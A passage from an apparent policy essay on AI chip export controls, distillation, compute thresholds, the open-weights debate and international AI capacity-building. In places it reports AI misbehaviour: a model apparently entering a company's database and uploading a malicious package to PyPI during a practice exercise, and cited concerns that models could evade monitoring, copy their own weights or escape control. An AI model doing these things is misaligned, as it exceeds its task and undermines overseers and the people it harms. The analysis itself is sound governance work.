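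China remains far behind the United States in computing power, even with the smuggled chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, found that about 75% of the computing power of documented AI clusters was in the United States and 15% in China, though its data covered only 10% to 20% of the world's total. The gap in production is wider. In a piece for the Hudson Institute, David Feith cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will produce only 1% to 2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Huawei's chips were also hard to use for the largest training runs because they had many defects and were scattered among competing developers, as Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* noted in 2025.

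These figures support, but don't prove, the claim that controls hold Chinese developers back. China might have lagged in chips anyway, and nobody can observe how much it would have bought without the controls. Feith adds that executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described shortages. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for his company than money.

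### DeepSeek's R1 and distillation

In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. R1 roughly matched o1, OpenAI's leading released reasoning model, in mathematics and programming, and many people concluded that the chip controls had failed.

DeepSeek's technical reports support the narrower conclusion that a skilled team could build R1 with chips that the first controls allowed. DeepSeek started from its V3 model, which it had trained on 2,048 H800s for about 2.8 million chip-hours. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 rule and could sell it in China for a year. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, training V3 comes to $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments, salaries and the cost of buying the chips. DeepSeek later said that turning V3 into R1 cost about another $294,000. The consultancy SemiAnalysis estimated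 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips of various kinds, many more than it used to train V3.

People who think that controls make Chinese developers more efficient often cite R1, with some justification. The H800's slow links gave DeepSeek a reason to use compute efficiently, and its engineers found ways for chips to communicate and calculate at the same time. However, any developer benefits from saving compute, and DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies with many more chips could use them too.

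A related claim is that chip shortages encourage companies to publish their models, because a developer that can't serve millions of users from its own data centres can still win them by letting other companies run the model. This is plausible, but Liang gave different reasons in the 36Kr interview. He considered open release part of DeepSeek's culture and a way to attract talented people, much as Sutskever had valued openness for recruitment at OpenAI. The controls reduce the number of models that Chinese companies can train, but if shortages do encourage publication, the controls also make those companies more likely to release weights that they can't later withdraw.

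Distillation, which trains a smaller model on a stronger model's outputs, further reduces the number of chips a developer needs. DeepSeek tested this when it released R1, training smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a difficult American mathematics contest. A model of the same size that learned by trial and error, without examples from R1, scored 47% and took more computing power to train.

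In this experiment DeepSeek owned the teacher model. A company can also use a competitor's model as the teacher, and OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had done this. DeepSeek denied copying OpenAI's reasoning but acknowledged that its web data probably included text generated by other companies' models. Chip controls do little to prevent distillation because the heavy computation has already been done in someone else's data centre. The teacher's developer has a better chance of preventing distillation because it can look for unusual patterns in customers' accounts, as Anthropic did with the operators linked to Alibaba.

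### Why abilities spread while the leaders stay ahead

Developers can get around a shortage of compute through smuggling and distillation. The compute needed for any given ability also falls over time, even for developers that comply with export controls. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes the relationship between investment and performance with the formula p = f_a(f_h(i)). An investment of i dollars buys f_h(i) operations, depending on the price of chips, and algorithms, f_a, turn those operations into performance, p. Chips get cheaper and algorithms get better, so the same investment leads to better performance each year.

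This has two effects. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys better performance, which helps the biggest spenders too. Pilz and colleagues illustrate both effects with a large company, a medium-sized one and an individual. The large company gains a new ability first, then the medium-sized company, then the individual. By then the large company has newer abilities that the others lack.

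The table starts with a $100 million training run and assumes that the compute needed for a fixed ability falls threefold every year while chip prices stay the same. That decline is a little faster than the trend Pilz and colleagues report for image recognition, where the requirement halved every nine months, or fell about 2.5-fold a year. The last column also assumes that the leader doubles its spending every two years.

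| Years later | Cost of the original ability | Leader's effective compute, same budget | Leader's effective compute, growing budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 1× | 1× |
| 1 | $33.3 million | 3× | 4.2× |
| 2 | $11.1 million | 9× | 18× |
| 3 | $3.7 million | 27× | 76× |

After three years, a developer can match the original model for $3.7 million, which many universities and small companies could afford. A leader that kept spending $100 million would by then be using the equivalent of 27 times the original compute, and one that increased its budget would be using 76 times as much. Cheaper chips would further reduce the cost of matching the original model.

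The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how long chip controls can delay a country. If it has a tenth of the compute it would otherwise have, it needs about 2.1 more years to reach a given ability, because 3 to the power of 2.1 is about 10. If it has half, the delay is less than eight months. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trailed closed models by only four to seven months in AISI's tests of hacking ability. On these assumptions, developers with between half and 70% of the leaders' compute would lag by that much, and Chinese developers almost certainly have less. Distillation and published methods probably explain part of why the lag is shorter than the compute gap would predict. Hacking tests may also be a poor measure of the gap in general ability.

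Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous abilities, including the ability to evade human control, to appear first in the models of the developers that spend the most. Governments can therefore learn a lot about future risks, including misalignment, by overseeing these few developers. This opportunity is temporary because others will reach the same abilities later, possibly without the leaders' safety staff or knowledge of their findings. Until then, the leaders can use their stronger models to build defences, although Pilz and colleagues doubt that this would work in fields such as biology, where attack may be much easier than defence.

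This pattern has exceptions. A leader gains little from extra compute on a task with a natural performance ceiling, so smaller developers can catch up. Leaders may also keep their best algorithms secret, which slows the access effect for everyone else. And a developer that publishes its model's weights lets others use the model without paying to train it.

### How many models a threshold would cover

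Several governments have used the amount of training compute to decide which models to regulate. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on the developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Compute is a convenient test because a developer can calculate it before training starts. But the number of models above any fixed threshold grows quickly.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast this growth. They projected how much compute the world will use for AI, estimated how much of it will go to training, and divided that among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. When they published in April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had passed 10^25 operations and two had passed 10^26. By the end of 2028, they expect between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 (median 165) and between 45 and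 148 above 10^26 (median 81). Epoch AI separately projected around 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth as much computation as the largest training run so far. It would cover only 14 to 16 new models a year, which a small team of inspectors could plausibly examine.

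A moving threshold works if only the strongest models are dangerous. If a particular ability is dangerous in any model, the threshold will soon rise past models that have it. A fixed threshold has a similar problem. If the compute needed for an ability falls threefold each year, one that takes 10^26 operations today will take 3.7 × 10^24 in three years, below both thresholds in Kumar and Manning's forecast. Regulators would then have more models to check and would still miss some that could do what the first regulated models did. Distillation makes this worse, since training a student model can take a small fraction of the compute used to train its teacher.

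These forecasts could be too high or too low. Kumar and Manning assumed that the compute in use for AI would grow about fourfold a year, but Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If growth in use slows to match, the counts will be lower than forecast. On the other hand, Kumar and Manning's data omit many less prominent models, and their counts exclude modified versions made by other companies.

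### Training across many sites

Compute thresholds are useful only if someone can detect the training runs that exceed them. Inspectors had hoped to look for one very large data centre, but developers have begun to spread training across several. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two versions of this. In distributed training, one company coordinates several data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, volunteers or small firms contribute computers over the internet, and the goal is to have nobody in charge.

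Both methods give each site a copy of the model and part of the training data. The sites train separately and then combine what their copies have learned. Chips used to need very fast connections because they combined their results constantly, but newer algorithms can reduce this communication by a factor of up to 500. When contributors around the world trained a model called INTELLECT-1, their computers synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

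Distributed training by a large company is a modest problem for oversight, because the company still needs the same number of chips and still answers to a government. A developer could cause a more serious problem by splitting a run among several cloud providers so that none of them sees enough to report it. Kryś and colleagues think investigators might detect this from patterns of internet traffic if the providers shared information, but developers could disguise the patterns.

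BIS's November 2026 rule partly addresses the problem by adding together data centres that work as a unit. But five unrelated providers, each renting out just under 760 H100s, might not know they had the same customer. Together their chips could perform 10^25 operations in about 11 weeks, plus the time lost to slower connections between them.

Decentralised training would be harder to stop. If participants can join without permission and the network reorganises itself when a computer drops out, no single company can switch it off. In mid-2025 such projects had trained models of around 10 billion parameters, which performed worse than ordinary models of similar size. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to stay ahead, partly because they can adopt the same techniques. They expect export controls to remain relevant because spreading chips out does not reduce the number needed. They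 also see a possible benefit, since decentralised projects could prevent a few companies from controlling all advanced AI.

### What chip controls do for oversight

Chip controls are most useful for preventing developers from building a dangerous system. A developer without enough compute can't train a frontier model, whatever its intentions or competence. This limit applies equally to models that would be misaligned and models that would be misused, although governments adopted the controls for other reasons.

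Export controls are less useful once a model exists. Khawam argues that they can still reduce the risks of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. One candidate is the hardware that runs the model, because running a large model at scale still takes specialised chips in data centres, as Kryś and colleagues point out. A government that can influence those data centres could cut off a criminal group running thousands of copies, or a misaligned system that was trying to spread, but it could do little about a few copies on privately owned machines. The November rule was not designed for this purpose, but it does give data centres a reason to find out who their large customers are.

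The controls both help and hinder efforts to learn which AI systems exist. Licence applicants under the January 2026 rule must list the remote users who are in China and certain other countries or belong to companies based there, but smuggled chips leave no such record. Tighter limits may therefore leave China with less compute while hiding more of what it has. ChinaTalk's supply-side analysis concluded that Washington cannot know how China uses its compute without checks on data centres' customers. Even perfect records of the hardware would not identify the models trained on it, and export controls reveal almost nothing about what American companies train at home, where most of the compute is.

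Chip controls do not directly help inspectors examine a model. An inspector who knows that a company used 10^26 operations to train a model knows that the model deserves attention, but not whether it deceives its users. Finding that out requires access to the model, and neither the Diffusion Rule nor its replacements made such access a general condition of buying chips.

The controls are weakest at holding the overseers to account. They give one government great power over who can build AI, and that government has reversed itself repeatedly. BIS issued the January rule without first seeking public comment, as export law allows, and put the November rule into effect on the day it opened a 60-day comment period. Sastry and colleagues had recommended procedural safeguards for any control on compute, partly because they feared such control would concentrate power.

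Limits on chips can also make inspection abroad harder to negotiate. A government has little reason to open its data centres to a country that is trying to keep chips out of them. Epoch found the discrepancy in Malaysian trade by comparing records that two other governments had chosen to publish, and Malaysia is now one of the five countries newly subject to licences. Nobody has shown that the controls prevented the United States from reaching a particular inspection agreement, but the Trump administration cited damage to relations with dozens of countries when it repealed the Diffusion Rule.

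In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, when nobody knows any team's capability, safety depends on the number of teams multiplied by the enmity between them. Suppose controls remove one of five teams but raise enmity from 0.8 to 1. The product is 4 in both cases, and with μ = 2 the risk of disaster stays at 50%. These invented numbers illustrate how resentment could cancel the benefit of having fewer developers. Supplying chips in return for inspection might avoid this, because a country that wants more chips would have a reason to let inspectors in.

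## 2023 to 2025: downloadable models and two rival safety strategies

Chip controls limit who can train a powerful model, but they don't stop people from copying one. In February 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, offered the weights of LLaMA, a new language model, only to researchers it approved case by case, as a compromise between keeping the model private and publishing it. The following month, CyberScoop reported, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Copies spread quickly through torrents, which let people share files without a central server.

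When a developer shares weights only with approved researchers, a leak by any one of them is enough to spread the weights beyond the group. As in the unilateralist's curse, the risk grows with the number of people who can act alone. The developer can avoid such leaks by having researchers use the model on its own servers, but then it also controls what they can examine.

Stanford researchers fine-tuned LLaMA to make Alpaca, a model that follows instructions, but they held back its weights while they discussed releasing them with Meta. *Runaway LLaMA*, a commentary from the time, called it ironic that bad actors would use the leaked model while conscientious researchers obeyed Meta's rules, and concluded that openness does more good than restricted release.

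Other developers, including Stability AI and the Allen Institute for AI, were already publishing weights deliberately, and Meta joined them with Llama 2 in July 2023. Users soon found that they could easily remove the refusals trained into downloaded models.

### The case for caution

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues argued that some models likely to appear soon would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that people adapt to many tasks.) They accepted that open source had so far done much more good than harm, and that existing models were probably not capable enough to cause the most extreme harms.

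They doubted that the benefits of open-source software would carry over to AI. Publishing ordinary software usually helps defenders more than attackers, because outsiders find security flaws and programmers fix them. Flaws in a model take longer to investigate, there may be no straightforward fix, and malicious users have reason not to install one. Attackers can also train the model in new harmful skills and study it for weaknesses.

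Most of this concerns misuse, but the points about repair apply equally to a misaligned model. Companies build products on published models, so a hidden fault would end up in many products, and their makers might never hear of the correction. Seger and colleagues also listed as possible dangers that a model could evade monitoring or copy its own weights out of a company, though they considered these more speculative than weapons or hacking.

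They recommended that developers test what a model could do after someone modifies it, as well as what it does at release. They also looked for safer ways to get the benefits of openness, such as staged release, special access for researchers and auditors, and public participation in decisions about AI. If companies would not adopt such measures voluntarily, governments could enforce them through licences, fines and liability law. Like Bostrom's partial openness, most of these alternatives let the developer decide who sees what.

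### The marginal-risk framework

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) objected that warnings about open models rarely compared them with what was already available. Getting an explanation of how a virus spreads from a model adds little danger if the same explanation is on Wikipedia. They proposed six steps for assessing a release's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what already exists. Several of the researchers worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face.

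They illustrated the steps with hackers who use AI to find vulnerabilities in software:

| Step | Question | Answer in February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Who would do what, and with what resources? | Individuals, small groups or states could automate the search for vulnerabilities |
| Existing risk | How serious is the threat without open models? | Attackers need only one vulnerability and already have free tools to look for it |
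| Existing defences | What protects people now? | Layered security, rewards for people who report vulnerabilities, and defenders' own searches |
| Marginal risk | What do open models add? | No known case of a malicious user succeeding with one |
| Ease of defence | Can defenders respond to the added risk? | Yes, because AI also helps them find vulnerabilities and analyse malicious software |
| Uncertainty | What does the answer assume? | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and better models don't greatly favour attackers |

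Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added little risk here. They reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people, because users could tune open image models to depict a particular person and run them on a phone. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had not completed all the steps. None of those six could show on its own that open models had increased the risk, though this didn't make them wrong.

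Closed models are a useful comparison because they are less safe than people tend to assume. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* found that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time with ten attempts. If a criminal can get the same help from a closed model, publishing an open one adds less risk than it seems to.

The answers on hacking are now out of date. In 2026, Claude Mythos 5 entered a real company's database, and AISI found that open-weight models were only months behind the best closed models at hacking. Anyone repeating the exercise would need to restart from the fourth step.

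The published framework sets aside AI takeover as speculative in a footnote, so it does not cover a model that causes harm without a malicious user. It could be adapted without much difficulty. The threat would be a fault that makes the model act against its users' intentions, and the baseline would be the same model running only on its developer's servers. Publishing the weights creates copies that nobody monitors or can recall, but it also lets more people look for the fault. Whether publication raises or lowers the risk depends on how likely the developer was to find the fault alone, and in 2024 there was very little evidence about that.

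### Small additions and a moving baseline

The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* warned of a "boiling frog" problem, in which many small additions to risk build up to an unacceptable total. Suppose a regulator allows any release that raises the yearly risk of a disaster by no more than a tenth of its current level. If the risk starts at 0.1%, 24 permitted releases that each use the full allowance would raise it to almost 1%.

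This happens because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts this moving baseline with a fixed one, such as the technology available in 2023. Measured against the fixed baseline, the 24th release would show the whole tenfold increase. Developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

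According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, some companies' policies go further and allow them to weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. The least careful developer can then lower the standard for everyone, much as Scott Alexander feared in 2015. Competitors may not publish the evidence needed for a comparison. Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes an open release that the developer had judged safe under its internal framework. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without comparable evaluations.

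Marginal risk can also be small when every developer is behaving dangerously. If three developers each have an independent 50% chance of causing the same catastrophe, the total chance is 87.5%. If any one of them stopped, it would still be 75%, so each can truthfully say that it adds only 12.5 percentage points. *Marginal Risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the concept for excusing unacceptable risks in this way.

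The obvious remedy is to set a limit on total risk before judging individual releases, as the January 2025 report recommended, but total risk is harder to measure than the difference in risk between two models. Even that difference is seldom measured. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues wrote that most evaluations still did not systematically compare open models with existing tools and closed models.

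### The American government decides to wait

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to report on the risks and benefits of open weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) collected 332 public comments. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024) recommended that the government monitor open models and prepare to act, but not restrict them yet.

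NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions on open weights were justified or that they never would be. It also thought restrictions would make that evidence harder to collect, because researchers outside the big companies rely on open weights to study AI safety. Restrictions could push researchers and investment abroad, and would achieve little if other countries kept publishing models.

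NTIA defined marginal risk strictly, counting a risk only if it was greater for open models than for closed ones, greater than the risk from other technologies, and additional to the risk from open models already in circulation. The last condition makes sense for a government deciding what to restrict, since it can't withdraw what people have already downloaded. Mistral, a French company, had published one of its models through BitTorrent, a system designed so that no single party controls it. But the condition also means that each new open release can raise the baseline for judging later ones. NTIA seems to have seen this danger, because it added that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to publish another.

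NTIA's most useful idea was to treat the capability lag between closed and open models as a "policymaking runway". Officials who examine the best closed models can learn what open models will soon be able to do, so NTIA wanted independent or government audits of some closed models, compulsory if necessary. These audits should work well for predicting hacking and other skills. They predict misalignment less reliably, because a closed model's tendency to deceive its users may come from the way one company trained it, and another company's model may have different faults.

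NTIA admitted two serious weaknesses in its plan. Evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after someone had released the dangerous model, and the government could not yet monitor and respond to many of the risks. Timing was also a problem, because NTIA took nine months to produce its report, longer than the lag AISI later found in hacking ability. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) still found no commonly adopted standards for deciding when to publish a model's weights.

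### Non-proliferation and adaptation

In March 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a stricter policy modelled on efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Governments do this partly by guarding fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. Under the proposal, governments would track advanced chips and help protect the weights of dangerous models from theft, and developers would build in safeguards to keep the models from helping attackers.

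These measures were meant to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other criminals. The three proposed a separate system of deterrence for rivalry between states. A state that tried to dominate the world through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, replied in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She agreed that AI might soon help terrorists carry out catastrophic attacks, but disagreed that governments could keep it from them indefinitely. Governments can follow the most advanced AI by watching the few developers with the largest computing clusters, she argued, but keeping a particular ability out of circulation, such as helping a novice make smallpox, is much harder because that ability gets cheaper every year. She compared this to controlling nuclear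 bombs if they needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could begin with enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

She proposed using the interval before an ability spreads as an "adaptation buffer". Once the best closed models show that an ability is coming, governments and companies can prepare for criminals to have it. They could build the newest models into security software, help power and water companies improve their defences, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. Toner also favoured limited delays to open release, because they lengthen the buffer. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had made a similar case the year before in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), arguing that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as more developers can build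 it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had both worked on the marginal-risk framework, rejected non-proliferation more completely in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argued that a model often can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A persuasive email might be marketing or fraud, and only the sender knows which. The main defences therefore have to be outside the model, in spam filters, secure browsers and trained staff. They also thought that non-proliferation would create new dangers. If most products depend on a few models, one flaw can affect all those products, and only the models' developers have the access needed for the deepest safety research.

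### What each strategy has to assume

Non-proliferation depends on dangerous abilities spreading slowly enough for governments to contain them. Toner observes that an ability that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. Supporters of controls can reply that this speed depends partly on whether companies choose to publish their models. Training costs fall gradually, but once a model is published, others can use it without paying to train it. Kapoor and colleagues calculated that training the Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at 2024 rental prices, but anyone could download them. If a few companies stopped publishing, they could therefore slow the spread considerably, although distillation would still let others catch up faster than training costs suggest.

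Adaptation also takes time, so fast spread is as bad for it as for non-proliferation. Hospitals and water companies can't replace their computer systems in a few months. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short, and she is pessimistic about how the world would cope if several new threats arrived within a few years. Her best answer is that preparation can start before an ability exists, as soon as tests show that it is close. In early 2025, AI companies were already warning that their models might soon help novices create known biological threats. Measurements from 2026 give a better idea of how long restrictions on access can delay the spread of an ability.

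The two sides also disagree about defence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's approach makes most sense if one successful attack could kill thousands or millions of people and no affordable defence would stop it. This is more plausible for engineered diseases than for hacking, where defenders can search their own systems for flaws first. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people still need materials and equipment to make a biological weapon, so governments can control those instead. They add that restrictions can deprive defenders of tools they need. Hugging Face experienced some of this in July 2026, when closed models refused to help it investigate a break-in. But a model may find a thousand vulnerabilities overnight, and Narayanan and Kapoor's strategy still depends on defenders installing the repairs.

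Both strategies require a lot from governments. To enforce non-proliferation, they would have to track chips, which smugglers have already moved by the hundred thousand, without building a surveillance system they could use against their critics. The United States would also need China's help, since Chinese companies publish most of the best open models. The two countries do share an interest in keeping weapons from terrorists, and Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays by American and Chinese experts on whether they could cooperate. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that even nuclear non-proliferation took decades of diplomacy and some military confrontation, although enriched uranium is a real physical bottleneck. The best defence of non-proliferation is that it can be temporary, since a delay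 of a year or two needs much less intrusive enforcement than a permanent ban. Toner would support such a delay.

Adaptation requires governments to spend money preparing for disasters that haven't happened, which they often fail to do. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves complain that governments invest far too little in preventing pandemics. If governments neglect defences until after a serious attack, the public may demand the harsh controls that supporters of adaptation wanted to avoid.

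### Misalignment in the two strategies

Toner leaves the danger of AI systems escaping human control out of her argument. She writes that people have long experience of adapting to criminals with better tools, but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves. She suspects that some supporters of non-proliferation are at least as worried about an AI takeover as about terrorism, and talk about terrorists because it sounds more respectable. If she is right, part of the public argument over open models has been about the wrong danger. Controls on the largest computing clusters seem to make more sense for watching the few developers who might first build a system that could escape control than for stopping a terrorist with a few chips.

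Narayanan and Kapoor apply their strategy to misalignment too, though they consider catastrophic misalignment speculative. They expect companies to give an AI system important work only after it has proved reliable in less important jobs, and they regard deception by AI as an engineering problem that developers can detect and correct. They also argue that the defences that stop criminals will stop a misaligned model. This last argument is persuasive, within limits. A software repository that screened out malicious packages would have blocked the one that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded to PyPI, whoever had sent it. But screening helps less if the defenders' own security software runs on a model with the same fault.

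The PyPI incident is harder to reconcile with the essay's picture of gradual trust, because the model was doing a practice exercise, not an important job. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the essay, makes the broader objection that AI may affect the world gradually at first and then stop behaving like earlier technologies.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the two dangers require opposite policies. Limiting AI to a few developers might help contain a superintelligence but would concentrate power, while encouraging open models would spread power but might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend starting with measures that help in either case, such as whistleblower protection, compulsory incident reporting and early warning systems. They also favour cautiously promoting open models for now, with governments ready to change policy if AI develops differently from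 what the pair expect. A change would come too late for models already published, including any whose faults had prompted it.

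## 2024 to 2026: helping more countries build and check AI

Toner's plan to prepare for dangerous abilities before they spread assumes that governments have people who can understand the warning and act on it, but many governments have hardly any. In 2024, 59% of UN member states had no national AI strategy, and neither did 84% of the least developed countries, according to the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). The UN, China, India and the United States have started or promoted programmes that they say will spread AI more widely.

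### Using, building and checking AI

AI capacity has three parts that affect oversight differently, though these programmes tend to treat it as one thing. A country can *use* AI if its people have internet connections, skills and access to a model. It can *build* AI if it has the chips, data and engineers to train a model or adapt an existing one. It can *check* AI if it has people who know how to test a model, access to the models they want to test, and some way to get the results acted on.

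Only the third directly adds an overseer. Wider use helps indirectly. A nurse who works with a model in Swahili every day may notice mistakes that its American developer never sees, but she needs someone to report them to. Engineers who have trained models know where faults tend to come from and can take jobs at a testing institute. A country with its own AI industry also has a reason to join negotiations over AI rules, though its companies may lobby for weak ones.

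Building AI in more countries can also make oversight harder, because it adds developers to inspect. How much harder depends on what they build. Adapting an open-weight model to a local language adds no competitor at the frontier, but it does add another modified model to the many that nobody has listed. A country that trained its own frontier model would join the race that Armstrong and colleagues described.

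The UN report sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" to "AI developers", based on computing power, data, skilled workers, international collaboration, national strategy and the size of the digital economy. Countries in the upper tiers are supposed to have laws for managing risks, but the six measures don't include the ability to test a model. A country could apparently reach the top tier without employing anyone who can tell whether its models deceive their users. The United Nations also favours helping poorer countries adapt open and shared models because training new ones costs too much, but this works only while developers keep publishing weights.

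### Who has the computing power

In June 2025 the *New York Times* reported that Oxford University researchers had found data centres specialised for AI in only 32 countries, about one in six. American and Chinese companies ran more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations used for AI work. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues found a similar concentration of computing power in their survey of AI clusters.

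Hosting a data centre gives a government some authority over it, such as the power to demand records or cut off electricity, but not access to the models inside, which may belong to a foreign company. A government that pays for its own chips has more say over how they are used. India approved about $1.2 billion for its national AI programme in 2024 and by late 2025 had arranged for researchers and start-ups to rent about 38,000 AI chips cheaply. The public programme is large, but it has fewer chips than SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek alone could use.

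A country needs much less computing power to check a model than to train one. In one recent hacking evaluation, government testers gave each model 119 tasks, with ten attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt. Testing one model would therefore take at most about 3 billion tokens and cost about $6,000 at an illustrative price of $2 per million, which almost any government could afford. Testers who want to retrain a large model or study its internal activity need far more hardware, and they can't do either with a closed model unless the developer agrees.

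### What the programmes have delivered

On July 1, 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, a resolution that China proposed, more than 140 countries sponsored and the United States supported (ABC News, *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*). It encourages richer countries to share knowledge, train people and set up joint laboratories. It sets no budget and excludes military AI. The preamble lists evaluation and testing among the stages in an AI system's life, but none of the fifteen operative paragraphs contains a request to help countries test AI.

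Money has been scarce since then. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global fund with a target of $3 billion, according to Global Issues' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund to ensure AI* (2026). A month earlier, he had warned that the UN faced "imminent financial collapse" because members had not paid their contributions. Franczak and Abrar (2026), in *Moving from Crisis Management to Resource Mobilization in the UN80 Process*, add that rich countries were sharply cutting development aid at the same time. The UN is unlikely to supply much of the $3 billion, since it is struggling to pay its own staff.

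The UN has had more success setting up institutions. The General Assembly appointed a scientific panel of 40 experts in February 2026, over American objections, and the panel published a preliminary report in July. Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio cited growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI systems and said there was no scientific guarantee that more capable systems would not cause catastrophic harm, either on their own or through malicious use. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) also describes the panel's main worry about evidence, which is that governments may be too late to act on it by the time it is clear. NTIA had admitted the same weakness in its plan for open models.

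The panel reviews existing research and does not test models itself. It could still help a government without its own experts, but only if governments trust it. Tony Oweke used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries. He argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies lose authority if they are politically out of touch or politically controlled.

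Delegations from 163 countries attended the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Few other meetings on AI have included so many governments. The co-chairs saw growing agreement that countries need "capacity, not access alone", according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, but still saw differences over what AI governance should cover and which institutions should do it. The next session is in May 2027, and its co-chairs must try to agree on priorities in time for a UN review that September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The sessions are ten months apart, which is longer than the time by which AISI found open-weight models trail closed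 models at hacking.

The American programme mainly aims to sell AI abroad. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote "full-stack" export packages, in which a group of companies offers foreign buyers chips, data centres, models and applications together. The order was partly meant to make other countries less dependent on technology from America's adversaries. Federal agencies can support the packages with loans and guarantees, but the order set no budget or number of chips. The packages must include security measures for the models. However, the order did not require sellers to give buyers the means to examine the models independently, so a buyer could gain much more capacity to use AI than to check it.

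In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42, of the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, of Saudi Arabia, to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips if they met security and reporting requirements. Each company could therefore receive about as many chips as India's national programme had gathered, and the chips would be newer.

China's main offer is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on July 16, 2026, among them Russia, Indonesia, Brazil, Pakistan and Ethiopia. Eight more, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) lists broad aims, such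 as keeping AI "beneficial, safe and fair", but no budget.

President Xi Jinping made the most concrete promise, pledging 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries, as reported in China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Shared equally among the 134 countries that Oweke represented, that is seven or eight people per country each year. Xi's pledge was for AI training in general, but even so few people could staff a small testing institute if they learned to evaluate models.

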